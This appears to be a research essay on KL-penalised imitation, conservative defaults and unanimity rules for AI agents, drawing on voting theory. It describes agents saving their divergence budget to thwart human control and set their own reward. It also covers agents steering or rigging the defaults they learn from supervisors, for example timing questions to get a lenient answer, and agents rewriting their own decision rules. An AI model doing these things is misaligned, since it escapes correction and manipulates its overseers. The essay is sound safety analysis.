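Proposition 2 shows that the description length of the simplest event that has yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. The proof uses only a step counter. Reaching step *T* is an event that has never happened before, and some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. At step 900,000, for example, "step one million" and "step 10^100" are both still ahead.

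The proposition doesn't limit how long the agent must wait for that simplest event, and an agent with a finite life may never reach it. But the agent doesn't need to wait for something new that is short to describe, because the number of the current step is always new and takes only roughly log₂ *T* + 2 log₂ log₂ *T* bits to write down, or about 40 bits at step one billion. Cohen and colleagues see a practical counterpart in self-driving cars, whose developers keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite their enormous datasets.

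### Being close to the imitator is not being close to the demonstrator

Part of the problem comes from KL divergence itself and would arise even without programs or new events. Proposition 1 states that two policies can each be close to a third in KL divergence and still be infinitely far from each other. Suppose the farmer never opens the sluices in a flood, but the imitator opens them with a probability of one in a thousand. Her divergence from the imitator is then 0.001 nats, so the imitator is excellent by the usual training measure. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the farmer, because the agent sometimes opens the sluices in a flood.

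Training the imitator on the farmer's records can make her divergence from the imitator small, but it doesn't ensure that the agent's divergence from the farmer is small, which is what the designer wants.

Other measures of closeness do worse. The *total variation distance* between two policies is the largest gap between the probabilities they give any set of outcomes. If a designer caps it at 0.1, the agent can shift a tenth of its probability onto whatever scores best, including something no demonstrator would ever do. Under such a cap, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the score, even when the imitator is perfect (Theorem 2). A KL budget at least rules out any action to which the imitator gives zero probability, but an imitator with every program on its list gives zero probability to very few actions.

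### Waiting for something new, or bringing it about

The total KL divergence over an agent's lifetime is the divergence before an unprecedented event plus the expected divergence after it. The agent can therefore copy the imitator exactly until the event and keep its whole KL budget for afterwards. This plan stays within the budget, so the best plan within the budget must score at least as well. Only an agent that looks ahead would save its budget in this way.

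Cohen and colleagues explicitly make further assumptions to get from this result to a catastrophe. They consider an agent that acts in the real world and could get maximal reward by thwarting human control and setting its own reward. They assume that only unsafe strategies like this one keep reward near its maximum permanently, and that the agent is clever enough to recognise them. Under these assumptions, a loose lifetime budget wouldn't stop the agent from using such a strategy, even if the demonstrators never would.

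The theorem shows that the agent can gain by waiting for a new event. The paper doesn't prove the further inference that the agent would also gain by *causing* one. That would be an incentive to shift the default, because the agent would be acting to make the imitator's later predictions more permissive. The inference is plausible if waiting loses the agent a lot of reward. An agent with a short life collects high reward for longer when the flood comes early, and it might break a dam to get one. But the farmer wouldn't break a dam, so doing it would use up some of the agent's budget for departing from the imitator, before a new event had reduced how much each departure uses. The step counter also supplies new events without the agent having to cause them. If the incentive exists, it probably favours small acts that hardly depart from the imitator, such as an odd entry in the agent's own log,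 over dramatic ones.

### Using the conservative imitator as the base

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to measure the budget from the conservative imitator instead, the one that gives each action the lowest probability that any leading model gives it. Write ν_α for this imitator and μ for the true model of the demonstrator. Theorem 3 is the earlier guarantee that, if α is small enough, μ very probably stays among the leading models forever. As long as it does, ν_α never gives an action more probability than μ does. A smaller base probability makes every departure dearer, so for any policy π

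$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\nu_\alpha) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu).$$

By Theorem 4, any policy that stays within budget of the imitator also stays within the same budget of the demonstrator. If she would never take some action, every policy with a finite budget also gives it zero probability. The guarantee in Theorem 3 applies to data from the demonstrator, so the imitator must leave the agent's own actions out of its weights, as the original conservative imitator does.

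In the flood, suppose that α is small enough for model B to count as a leading model. Model A assigns a 1% probability to opening the sluices and 99% to closing them, while B assigns 100% to opening and 0% to closing. The lowest probabilities are therefore 1% for opening and 0% for closing. Opening the sluices now carries a penalty of 6.6 bits every morning, which doesn't shrink with repetition. Closing them is forbidden because of B's 0%, so the agent has to ask the farmer. When she closes the sluices, B's weight falls to zero, and from the next morning the agent can close them by itself.

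The example also shows that the agent may do nothing on its own if the leading models disagree enough, because the lowest probability they assign is then zero for every action. Someone has to be available to answer, though less and less often. Nobody knows how to build a practical version for a large model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble (several models trained separately) might be a step towards one, but they are reluctant to endorse that where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every important possibility.

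A commenter in the same forum discussion raised a more basic objection, that the plan works until you want the AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. Cohen and colleagues largely concede this, claiming only a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman" performance.

The copying argument already worked in the designer's favour in the mentor-guided agent of 2020. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses it more simply. It describes an agent that always receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that rewards as low as −*L* are possible. In the copies of its world models, every reward after a new event is −*L*, so an agent used to good rewards has little to gain from the event and much to lose. Whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. If the copies hold a millionth of the weight, an *L* of about two million is enough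 to trigger this.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, if *L* is large enough, the agent's own optimising policy is never the first to cause any event that a sufficiently short program can detect. If the mentors have short programs, this rules out every action that no mentor would take. They also prove a rate at which the agent catches up with its best mentor, a guarantee the 2020 agent lacked.

The agent is uncomputable, and it can't tell good novelty from bad, so it misses harmless improvements that its mentors could never achieve. It might build a successor without its safety constraints, which a mentor might be unable to stop. The limit on the expected number of safety handovers is finite but can be huge. It is about 14 billion when *L* is two million, the discount is 1% per step and the true world has a starting weight of 2^(−100).

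### What developers do now

In the abstract of the conference version, published in July 2025, Cohen and colleagues repeat the claim that developers train all cutting-edge language models with a KL penalty. By then, several published training recipes did not use one.

*DAPO* (2025), a recipe for training models that write out long chains of reasoning, omits the KL penalty because such models are expected to move far from their starting point anyway. Its reward comes from a rule that checks the final answer, which avoids the errors of a learned reward model. *Magistral* (2025) drops the penalty for similar reasons, and because keeping a second copy of the model for comparison takes too much computing. *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets the penalty to zero because it might discourage new behaviour, such as answering quickly or stopping a line of reasoning early.

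Others have kept the penalty. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a model for research on catalysts, is penalised for straying from an earlier version that learned from example answers, partly to prevent degraded language and "exploitative outputs". The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes the penalty in its standard account of training on human feedback, and *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) calls such penalties widely used. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers also use them when training reasoning models on answers that a program can check. Published recipes don't show what every leading company does, but it is no longer accurate to say that all of them use the penalty.

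Whether a developer can safely drop the penalty seems to depend on the reward. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), training with the penalty gave much better results than training without it when the reward model was an ordinary learned one. Training without the penalty did better when the reward model was deliberately trained to be pessimistic, which moves the caution from the default into the reward.

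Even when training keeps the penalty, it may not be the one the theorem assumes. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that GRPO, a popular training method that scores each answer against others to the same question, usually estimates the KL divergence using answers from a slightly older version of the model. Without a correction for this, the estimate is not the true KL divergence.

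The default itself may also move, which is a bigger change. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) kept a KL term but periodically replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model being trained. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses the extreme case, in which the penalty in each round of training is measured from the previous round's policy. Actions with zero probability stay impossible, but any other action can become nearly certain.

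Suppose that one action earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, that the base policy takes that action with probability one in a million, and that the penalty subtracts one unit of reward per nat of divergence from the reference. If the reference stays fixed at the base policy, the optimal policy raises that probability only to about 2.7 in a million, however long training lasts. If each round instead uses the previous round's policy as its reference, the odds of the action grow by a factor of 2.7 per round. The action's probability passes one half after 14 rounds and reaches 99.8% after 20.

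Such a penalty can still be useful for other reasons. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), the comparison method penalises the model for moving away from a recent snapshot of itself, and training collapsed without this penalty when rewards were sparse. The penalty limits how far the agent moves in one round, but not how far it ends up from the people whose behaviour it started with.

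## Theory: when the agent's own choices set its next default

When training penalizes an agent for departing from the previous round's policy, small steps can add up to a large change from where it started. The unanimity rule permits fewer steps. But if today's action becomes tomorrow's default, an agent that looks ahead has to weigh both the action's immediate reward and its effect on what the agent will do the next time its models' rankings differ.

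### A default that only moves upwards

Economists and philosophers first asked whether someone who can't rank all her options can be exploited. *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, by Bales, Cohen and Handfield, describes how this might happen. A person has no preference between A and B, and none between A and B+, a slightly better version of B. She starts with A and swaps it for B. She then pays ten cents to swap B for B+, because she prefers B+ to B. Finally, she swaps B+ for A, which leaves her where she started but ten cents poorer. This cycle is called a money pump, and she loses another ten cents each time it is repeated.

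Inertia prevents the money pump at the first step, because a person who holds A doesn't swap it for something she can't rank against A. In Bewley's basic version, which covers surprise offers, whatever she accepts becomes her new starting point. Each new option has to be better than the one she holds under every distribution in her set, so no chain of swaps leads back to the beginning. For example, a watering program that has switched from light watering (5 tonnes in the wet model, 3 in the dry) to the new schedule (6 and 4) will then switch only to an option that yields more than 6 tonnes in the wet model and more than 4 in the dry.

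This also limits drift, because after any number of accepted offers, the program's routine is still better than its original one under every plausible model. But this holds only while the models and the value of each routine stay the same. If the soil changes and the new schedule becomes worse than light watering only under the dry model, the program will keep the schedule, even though it would never have switched to it from light watering in those conditions.

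Bewley has another version for offers that a person expects. Each period brings new actions, and she uses them only if that is better, from that moment on, than not using them. An accepted offer doesn't have to become her new starting point. He proves that if the offers are independent of one another, some plan meets this condition and no other plan is better under every distribution. Without independence, there may be no such plan.

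### An offer worth planning for

Bewley also gives an example in which ignoring possible offers is clearly a mistake. A person spends money now and in a later period, and spending *x* in either period is worth log(1 + *x*) to her. Her income arrives in the later period, 3 if times are bad and 5 if they are good, and she can borrow against it without interest. She thinks the chance of bad times is between one sixth and one third. Before she finds out which it is, there is a small chance α that an insurer will offer her two units in bad times in exchange for one in good times.

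Suppose she ignores the insurer and borrows 2, which is the best plan if the chance of bad times is one third. She will have 1 to spend in bad times and 3 in good times. The insurer then offers her a small policy that pays *a* in bad times. Buying it would raise her expected value by about *a*/12 if the chance of bad times is one third, but lower it by about *a*/48 if the chance is one sixth. Since the policy doesn't raise her expected value under all the probabilities she considers, she refuses it under the inertia assumption.

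She could instead have borrowed slightly more at the start, by an amount ε, and planned to buy ε units of insurance if the offer came. For very small ε, her gain per unit of ε is:

| Chance of bad times | If the insurer makes the offer | If the insurer doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| One third | +1/12 | 0 |
| One sixth | +1/48 | +1/24 |

For probabilities in between, the gain lies between these values. So the plan that ignored the insurer is worse under every probability she considers, even if the chance of an offer is one in a million.

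The example depends on the borrower choosing a plan that was optimal only at the edge of her range of probabilities. If she had chosen the best plan for a chance below one third, she could reasonably have ignored an unlikely offer. Bewley doesn't want to forbid plans at the edge, because sometimes only they improve on the status quo under every distribution. He defends inertia by arguing that nobody can plan a whole lifetime in advance, because imagination is limited and no amount of computing power would remove that limit. A designer who makes an agent myopic to stop it from planning around its default accepts losses like the borrower's.

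### What the agent never finds out

Another drawback of deferring to the status quo is that institutions may never learn what the alternatives are worth, as Manski (2013) points out in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*. He discusses voting and two-party negotiation, but a program that never tries an action has the same problem, because it collects no records of the results.

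Suppose a new schedule adds 2 tonnes a year if it suits the soil and loses 1 tonne a year if it doesn't, and the farm has ten years to run. The program could test the schedule on a tenth of the field for one year, which would gain 0.2 tonnes or lose 0.1. If the test went well, it could use the schedule everywhere for the other nine years and gain another 18 tonnes. The models the program considers plausible differ in the probability *p* that the schedule suits the soil. A myopic program runs the test only if *p* is above one in three under every model. A foresighted program needs *p* to be above only one in 183 under every model, so it will usually run the test.

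Foresight doesn't help if one plausible model sets *p* at zero. Under that model the test loses 0.1 tonnes with no chance of a later gain, which is enough to block it. A set of models that assign only probabilities of zero or one, and that disagree, can therefore keep the agent on its default forever. Nonzero probabilities don't always solve this, because a model that sets *p* at one in 1,000 would also block the test.

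Manski's remedy is to allow partial adoption. In *Adaptive partial policy innovation* (2008) he uses the minimax-regret criterion, which picks the option whose worst shortfall from the best choice in hindsight is smallest. If the new schedule covers a share *s* of the field for one year, the shortfall is 2(1 − *s*) when the schedule suits the soil and *s* when it doesn't. The two are equal at *s* = 2/3, so the criterion puts two thirds of the field under the new schedule. He shows that when the best policy is ambiguous, the criterion always splits the population, except in cases with large fixed costs or moral objections to unequal treatment. This rule is much bolder than unanimity, since it would put most of a field under an untested schedule. That is acceptable for a crop but less so where a failure can't be undone.

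### Freezing and shifting

Foresight helped the program with the test plot, but it has a less welcome effect once the program can predict that this year's action will be next year's default. Let K be the current default, watering through channels, and let S be the alternative, sprinklers. The program has two plausible models, M1 and M2, and plans for two years without discounting. It knows that it will follow the unanimity rule next year too, and that it won't have enough records by then to rule out either model.

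Next year's default matters only if the models' rankings differ next year. If both favour K or both favour S, the program does that, whatever its default. So let *d* be the advantage of S over K this year under a given model, *p* the probability that the rankings will differ next year, and *g* the average advantage of S under that model in the cases where they differ. The program chooses S this year only if

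$$d + p\,g > 0 \quad \text{under both models.}$$

In the *freezing* case, sprinklers would yield 1 tonne more than channels this year under M1 and 2 tonnes more under M2. Next year there is an even chance that the river turns salty. If it does, sprinklers will yield 6 tonnes less than channels under M1 and 6 tonnes more under M2. If it doesn't, channels will yield more under both models. The value of choosing sprinklers this year is therefore 1 − 3 = −2 under M1 and 2 + 3 = 5 under M2. One negative value is enough to rule out the switch, so the program keeps its channels, even though sprinklers would yield more this year under both models.

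In the *shifting* case, both models predict that sprinklers will yield 1 tonne less than channels this year. Next year will bring either mildew or rust, with equal chances. Under M1, sprinklers will yield 8 tonnes more than channels in a mildew year and 1 tonne less in a rust year. Under M2, these figures are swapped. Whichever disease arrives, the models will disagree about which system is better, so the program will use next year's default. Under each model, having sprinklers as that default is worth an expected (8 − 1)/2 = 3.5 tonnes. The program accepts the 1-tonne loss and installs sprinklers now because this makes them next year's default.

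That is an incentive to shift the default, since the program wouldn't have installed the sprinklers if its default were going to stay the same. The program follows the unanimity rule every year, yet next year it is certain to use sprinklers even though one of its models favours channels. Its old default would have prevented this.

Two simpler programs do neither of these things. One is myopic, so it compares only this year's yields, and its default still moves. The other looks ahead, but its default returns to channels every winter. The table gives each program's total yield in tonnes compared with using channels throughout, under M1 and then under M2:

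| | Freezing case | Shifting case |
|---|---|---|
| Foresighted, default moves | 0, 0 (keeps channels) | +2.5, +2.5 (installs sprinklers) |
| Myopic, default moves | −2, +5 (installs sprinklers) | 0, 0 (keeps channels) |
| Default returns to channels | +1, +2 (sprinklers this year only) | 0, 0 (keeps channels) |

The myopic program doesn't choose actions for their effect on its later default, but in the freezing case its default still drifts. It chooses the sprinklers for this year's yield and is then stuck with them if the river turns salty, which under M1 loses more than the sprinklers gained. The program whose default returns to channels does better than the foresighted one in the freezing case, under both models. In the shifting case it does worse under both, because it forgoes sprinklers that are worth having in expectation under each model. Whether that loss is a defect depends on why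 the designer chose channels. If the designer took the default from a farmer's habits to guard against errors that both models share, losing 2.5 tonnes may be acceptable.

The program loses a tonne in the shifting case only because the same choice sets both its action and its next default. *Explicit and implicit status-quo determination in dynamic bargaining* (Zápal, 2012) compares committees where today's policy automatically becomes the next status quo with committees that set the next status quo explicitly. With the explicit arrangement, the watering program would use channels this year and name sprinklers as next year's default, for a gain of 3.5 tonnes under both models. That removes the waste, but it also gives the agent direct control over the default that is supposed to restrain it.

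### Voters whose last agreement is the default

Political economists have long studied this situation with voters in place of models. In *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2010), two voters choose between two policies, 1 and −1, in every period. The current policy stays unless both vote to replace it, and whatever they adopt becomes the next status quo. Voter *k* gets θ_k from policy 1 and −θ_k from policy −1. A new pair of θs is drawn each period from the same distribution, and the two may be correlated. A budget is the standard example. Everyone may want to spend more in a recession, but fiscal conservatives who agree to it must expect others to block a return to lower spending afterwards.

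Dziuda and Loeper prove that there is essentially one equilibrium, in which each voter has a threshold *c* and votes for policy 1 when her θ is above it. With a fixed status quo both thresholds would be zero, so each voter would simply vote for what she prefers now. With a moving one, the thresholds follow a recursion. Let *t* be the number of periods left, δ the discount factor, *f* the density of the θs, and *D*(*c*) the set of cases in which one voter is above her threshold and the other below hers. Then

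$$c_k^{\,t+1} = \delta \int_{D(c^{\,t})} \big(c_k^{\,t} - \theta_k\big)\, f(\theta)\, d\theta, \qquad c^{\,1} = (0,0).$$

Nothing comes after the last period, so its thresholds are zero. One period earlier, a voter's threshold is minus her discounted average preference over the cases where the two voters will disagree. This is the watering program's condition in other notation. Her bias depends on what she tends to want *when the other voter wants the opposite*. She can be balanced between the two policies overall, and favour each equally often when the voters disagree, and still be biased because she cares more when she favours policy 1. The shifting case, with its 8 against 1, has the same structure.

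Dziuda and Loeper call the distribution of preferences polarised if the two voters' biases would point in opposite directions in the second-to-last period, and congruent if they would point the same way. The freezing case is polarised and the shifting case is congruent. Dziuda and Loeper describe the same effects as in these cases. When preferences are polarised, a voter may block a policy that both currently prefer, and when they are congruent, both may approve a policy that neither currently prefers.

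#### How the bias feeds itself

With polarised voters, the bias grows as the horizon lengthens. If both are a little biased, they disagree more often, so the status quo is more likely to decide the outcome, so it becomes more worth fighting over. The recursion is easy to follow when both voters respond to a shared shock that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. Let one voter's θ be the shock plus 0.3 and the other's the shock minus 0.3. If they vote sincerely, they disagree 30% of the time. With their biases, the probability *x* that they disagree follows

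$$x_{t+1} = 0.3 + \delta\,x_t^{\,2}$$

for as long as it stays below 1. With δ = 0.8 it climbs from 30% to 37% and so on towards 50%, and then stops. With δ = 1 it has no resting point. It is 50% with four periods left and 75% with eight, and with ten periods left the voters disagree whatever happens.

Dziuda and Loeper prove this pattern in general. Bias increases with patience and with the distance between the voters. If the voters are far enough apart, very patient ones ignore current circumstances altogether, and policy never changes. The distance needn't be large. In an example with normally distributed preferences averaging 0.22 for one voter and −0.22 for the other, they calculate that sufficiently patient voters reach complete gridlock, although their actual preferences agree with probability 0.64. In the published version, *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (2016),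 they add that gridlock can occur between voters with arbitrarily similar preferences if they are patient enough.

Congruent voters behave less predictably. If both are biased towards policy 1, each can rely on the other to vote for it and has less need to secure it herself, so the bias can shrink, reverse or swing back and forth. In one example, two voters whose average preferences are 1 and 1.1 end up with strong biases towards different policies. This example works only if extreme preferences are fairly common.

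Adding voters makes the bias worse if changing policy requires broad agreement. Dziuda and Loeper consider a group of voters ordered from left to right, all subject to a shared shock. Requiring more votes to change policy makes more extreme voters decisive. These voters are already more biased, and the higher threshold increases their bias further. Under simple majority rule the bias disappears, because the middle voter always gets her way and has no reason to protect herself against the others. A designer could similarly let an agent leave its default when leaving is better under most of its models. That would weaken the incentive to manage the default, but it would also give up much of the caution that the unanimity rule was meant to provide.

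In an extension, preferences carry over unchanged each period with probability π, and the bias is proportional to 1 − π. Voters who expect today's conditions to continue therefore vote nearly sincerely. But if long-lasting conditions become more common, patient voters are more biased whenever conditions are temporary, because a bad status quo could then bind them for a long time.

Dziuda and Loeper (2018), in *Dynamic Pivotal Politics*, extend the analysis to a model of lawmaking. The polarising effect again grows with the degree of consensus the institution requires, and also with the volatility of the environment and with how far apart voters expect future policy makers to be. In equilibrium, voters also counteract any bias built into the voting rule, so a budget procedure that favours low spending achieves less than a model of sincere voters would predict. If foresighted agents behave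 similarly, a designer who tilts the rule towards a safe action should expect the tilt to have less effect than it would on sincere agents.

#### When a fixed default does better

A moving status quo gives a voter some reason to give way when she cares little and hold out when she cares a lot, because voting for a policy now also means accepting it as the next status quo. Dziuda and Loeper weigh this benefit against the harm from the bias. If the thresholds converge as the horizon grows, and one further condition holds, then some fixed status quo gives higher total welfare than a moving one over a long enough horizon. The condition holds if both long-run biases point the same way, in which case the fixed status quo is better for each voter separately. It also holds if one voter consistently leans further towards policy 1 than the other, whatever their average preference. Dziuda and Loeper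 construct a distribution outside these conditions for which the moving status quo does better.

Under the theorem, some fixed status quo does better, but it may not be the one already in place. In the shifting case, fixing the default at channels adds nothing, while fixing it at sprinklers yields 3.5 tonnes under both models, since the program still uses channels this year by unanimous preference and sprinklers next year by default. Legislatures get something close to a fixed status quo from sunset clauses, which repeal a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. Dziuda and Loeper note that legislators may not adopt these clauses even though they would help, because a voter who expects her policy to pass without one will vote against adding it.

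### Do models behave like voters?

Voters have different interests and act strategically, whereas an agent's models share one objective and differ in what they predict. The strategic difference matters little, because each voter in Dziuda and Loeper's model acts as if her vote were decisive. Her choice depends only on her own preference and threshold, even if she knows the other voter's preferences exactly. A foresighted agent does the same calculation when it computes the total value of an action under each model, given how it will itself decide later. This calculation doesn't require the models to have interests of their own.

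The difference between interests and beliefs is more serious, because evidence can settle a difference in beliefs. Suppose each model gives a probability *r* that next year's records will rule out the other model before the program has to choose. If they do, the program follows the remaining model and the default is irrelevant. In the freezing case, sprinklers this year are then worth 1 − 3(1 − *r*) under M1, so the program accepts them if *r* is above two thirds. In the shifting case, the gain from the new default falls to 3.5(1 − *r*), which is less than the tonne given up to get it once *r* is above about 71%. An agent that learns quickly therefore has less reason to manage its default, but Manski's argument suggests that an agent that rarely leaves its default may not learn quickly.

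Dziuda and Loeper's welfare result also needs adapting, because it adds up the welfare of two voters who both exist, whereas only one model can be true. A sum over models is meaningful only if the designer is willing to assign them probabilities, which the unanimity rule was meant to avoid. Comparisons that come out the same way under every model, such as the advantage of a returning default in the freezing case, carry over directly.

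Finally, the basic model draws preferences afresh from one fixed distribution, whereas an agent's models change with its records, and its actions affect those records. I know of no theorem that combines the moving default, the unanimity rule and learning, so the gridlock result is best read as a warning about patient agents whose models persistently disagree.

### Would the agent rewrite its own rule?

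If waiting, freezing and shifting all lose some value under every model, an agent that can change its own decision rule might prefer to do so. AI safety researchers have argued about this since 2019, mostly in terms of incomplete preferences, which the unanimity rule produces whenever two models rank a pair of options differently.

John Wentworth set out the favourable view of such preferences in *Why Subagents?* (2019). He describes a committee that must agree unanimously to any change of pizza. One member wants pepperoni and another wants mushrooms, so the committee keeps whichever it has. Its choice depends on where it started, so no single scale of value describes its behaviour, but nobody can run a money pump on it. Wentworth shows that any cycle-free preferences over a finite set of options match those of some unanimous committee. He offers financial markets as a real example, because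 traders never spontaneously redistribute wealth among themselves.

He later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that such a committee gains by rewriting its own rule. They use these values:

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John blocks a change from mushroom to anchovy and David blocks a change from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can miss a route from mushroom to pepperoni. Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract in which each gives up his veto with some probability. John's concession makes anchovy more common and David's makes it rarer. If they choose the probabilities so that these effects cancel, the only change is that they get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent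 with incomplete preferences has an incentive to complete them, and that the process stops only when a single utility function describes its behavior.

The watering program fits this argument. In the shifting case, it could replace the unanimity rule with an equal average of M1 and M2, then use channels this year and sprinklers next year. This would yield 3.5 tonnes under both models, compared with 2.5 from shifting the default by example. In the freezing case, it could commit itself to sprinklers this year and channels in a salty year, and gain 1 and 2 tonnes instead of nothing. The unanimity rule makes the program cautious about actions, but doesn't by itself make it cautious about dropping the rule. Both rewrites are better under every plausible model, so a program that applied the rule to the question of whether to rewrite itself would approve them.

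Wentworth and Lorell list weaknesses in their own argument. Their committee is myopic when it trades but foresighted when it signs the contract, which they think is realistic mainly if a designer, evolution or a training process provides the foresight. They also assume that both members expect the same offers. If the members' beliefs differ, there may be no probabilities that both find attractive, although bets or insurance between them might solve this. The problem is directly relevant to an agent whose models differ only in their beliefs, and nobody in the exchange resolves it.

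Elliott Thornley, who had proposed using incomplete preferences to build agents that don't resist shutdown, replied in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* that the argument covers only one decision rule, the myopic veto. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) he had already argued that money-pump arguments are not theorems and rest on assumptions that may be false. His alternative, the Caprice Rule, lets an agent choose freely between options it can't rank, as long as it avoids sequences of choices that leave it worse off than another available sequence. An agent that can see the route from mushroom through anchovy to pepperoni takes it, so it has nothing to gain from a contract. If the agent can't see the route, it doesn't know that it could do better and is under no pressure to change.

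He also disputed that rewriting always helps a myopic agent. Suppose an agent can't rank A and B, and it faces one of two equally likely traps. In the first, choosing A means missing an improved A, and in the second, choosing B means missing an improved B. If the agent picks A with probability *q*, it falls into the trap with probability 0.5*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*), which is one half whatever *q* is. Committing to either option therefore doesn't change the risk unless one trap is more likely than the other.

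Wentworth answered that a real agent doesn't know in advance which trades it will meet, and that small decision trees hide this. Thornley replied that an agent can treat an uncertain future trade as a lottery and apply the same rule to it. Wentworth also observed that in all of Thornley's examples the agent was indifferent to completing its preferences, never opposed to it. Thornley agreed that this was a problem. An agent that prefers *x* to *y* has a reason to protect that preference, since without it the agent would make choices it now dislikes, but an agent with no preference between them loses nothing by acquiring one.

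Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) tries to formalise the defence. It calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if it also never passes up a sure gain. Wentworth's unanimous committee is unexploitable but not opportunistic. Petersen proposes a rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, under which the agent compares whole plans and chooses among those acceptable to it at the time. He then derives conditions under which an agent with incomplete preferences isn't vulnerable. A commenter on the paper objected that this only moves the difficulty to the start, because if the agent settles on a plan at step zero, its open choices have already closed by then.

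Thornley's and Petersen's solution has a drawback when the default is learned. An agent that chooses freely among options it can't rank has no reason to rewrite itself, but it also has no default to constrain it. In the shifting case, it could plan on channels this year and sprinklers next year without changing its rule. It would then use the sprinklers even though one of its models rates them worse, which the unanimity rule is meant to prevent.

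The Caprice Rule also produces a kind of drift. One participant in the exchange suggested that every choice between unranked options creates a new preference that binds the agent later, so its preferences gradually fill in. Thornley accepted this, adding that the process finishes only after the agent has faced a wide enough range of options, which might take very long or never happen. A program that estimates its default each winter from its own choices the previous season builds up habits in much the same way.

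## Theory: when the agent can influence what its default is learned from

An agent that learns its default from its own past choices controls that default directly. If it learns from a person's choices instead, it may still influence the default indirectly, by affecting what she does, when she answers its questions, or which situations she faces.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) analysed a closely related problem in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, where an agent pursues a reward function while still learning from people what that function is. The definitions below adapt theirs by replacing the learned reward function with a learned default. Two of their results don't hold after this change.

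### Steering the answer

Suppose that an assistant program drafts a company's replies to customers. When its plausible models disagree about whether to send a reply at once or hold it for review, it follows a default, which it learns by asking its supervisor a single question each month. In the morning she says "wait" 80% of the time. In the evening, when she wants to go home, she says it 30% of the time. Her answer sets the default for the next 20 working days. Under every plausible model, a default of "send" scores 0.1 a day more than "wait", or 2 over the month. Holding the question back until the evening costs 0.2. (All the numbers are invented.)

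Asking in the morning earns the assistant 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 on average, and asking in the evening earns 0.7 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.2, so it asks in the evening. The unanimity rule doesn't prevent this, because every model predicts a gain from it.

To define the problem in general, let π be the agent's policy, *h* a complete record of what the agent did and observed, and ξ its starting beliefs about which environment μ it is in. Let ρ(*a* | *h*) be the probability that the default learned from *h* gives to action *a*. The expected default is then

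$$b_\pi(a) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi, \xi)\,\rho(a \mid h).$$

The learning process is *unriggable* if its expected result is the same for every policy, both at the start and from any later point onwards, and *riggable* otherwise. The assistant's process is riggable because the expected probability of "send" is 0.2 if it asks in the morning and 0.7 if it asks in the evening.

*Uninfluenceable* learning meets a stricter condition. There has to be a rule η that fixes the right default in each environment, so that anything the agent observes is only evidence about which environment it is in:

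$$\rho(a \mid h) = \sum_\mu \eta(a \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h, \xi).$$

Averaging over all records turns the right-hand side into the sum of η(*a* | μ) weighted by the agent's starting beliefs. This sum does not depend on the policy, so every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

Whether a process is riggable depends on the agent's beliefs as well as on the procedure. Armstrong and colleagues describe a child who will adopt whatever career a parent recommends, and who finds it easier to succeed as a banker than as a doctor. If the child knows that both parents would give the same answer but doesn't know which, asking either one only reveals that answer. But if the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing whom to ask.

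Rigging can be wasteful even by the agent's own standards. Suppose the banker's reward is 10, the doctor's is 1, and asking the mother reduces either reward by 1. The child still asks her, because that earns 9 instead of 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never chooses a policy when another would certainly have earned more under every reward function it might learn. If the process is riggable, some relabelling of the reward functions will make the agent choose such a policy.

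### Changing the answer but not its average

Now suppose the supervisor rules on each email separately by ticking a box labelled "send" for routine emails or one labelled "wait" for delicate ones. Half of the emails are delicate. Before the next email arrives, the assistant can swap the labels on the boxes. With or without the swap, the default is "send" half the time, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the assistant sends the delicate emails and holds the routine ones. If sending a delicate email scores 3, sending a routine one scores 1 and waiting scores 0, the swap raises the assistant's expected score from 0.5 to 1.5.

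In Armstrong and colleagues' version, a coin decides which side the agent plays in a game of chess, and the agent is normally rewarded if that side wins. If the agent can reverse the reward before the toss, it will, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. This kind of influence doesn't show up in the average, because the agent changes which side's win is rewarded after each result of the toss, but not how often each side's win is rewarded overall.

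They also prove a partial converse, that for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, over a large enough set of environments, that leads to the same best behaviour. This doesn't carry over to defaults, because the construction can require a mixture such as 1.5 times the banker's reward function minus 0.5 times the doctor's. That mixture is a valid reward function, but a default built the same way would send with probability 150% and wait with probability −50%. Their algebraic method for repairing a riggable process has the same problem. To bring the assistant's evening average from 0.7 back to 0.2, it would subtract 0.5 from every evening result, which would turn an answer of "wait" into a −50% chance of sending.

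The guarantee against pointless sacrifice fails too, if the agent works under a KL penalty. Suppose that the supervisor is equally likely to be lenient, sending 90% of doubtful emails, or strict, sending 10%, and that her files would show which. Nothing the assistant does can change the answer, so the process is uninfluenceable. Until it looks, its default is the average, 50%. Let sending score 3 and waiting 0, with a penalty of one unit per nat of divergence. Against a default that sends with probability *b*, the best achievable score is

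$$\log\big(b\,e^3 + 1 - b\big),$$

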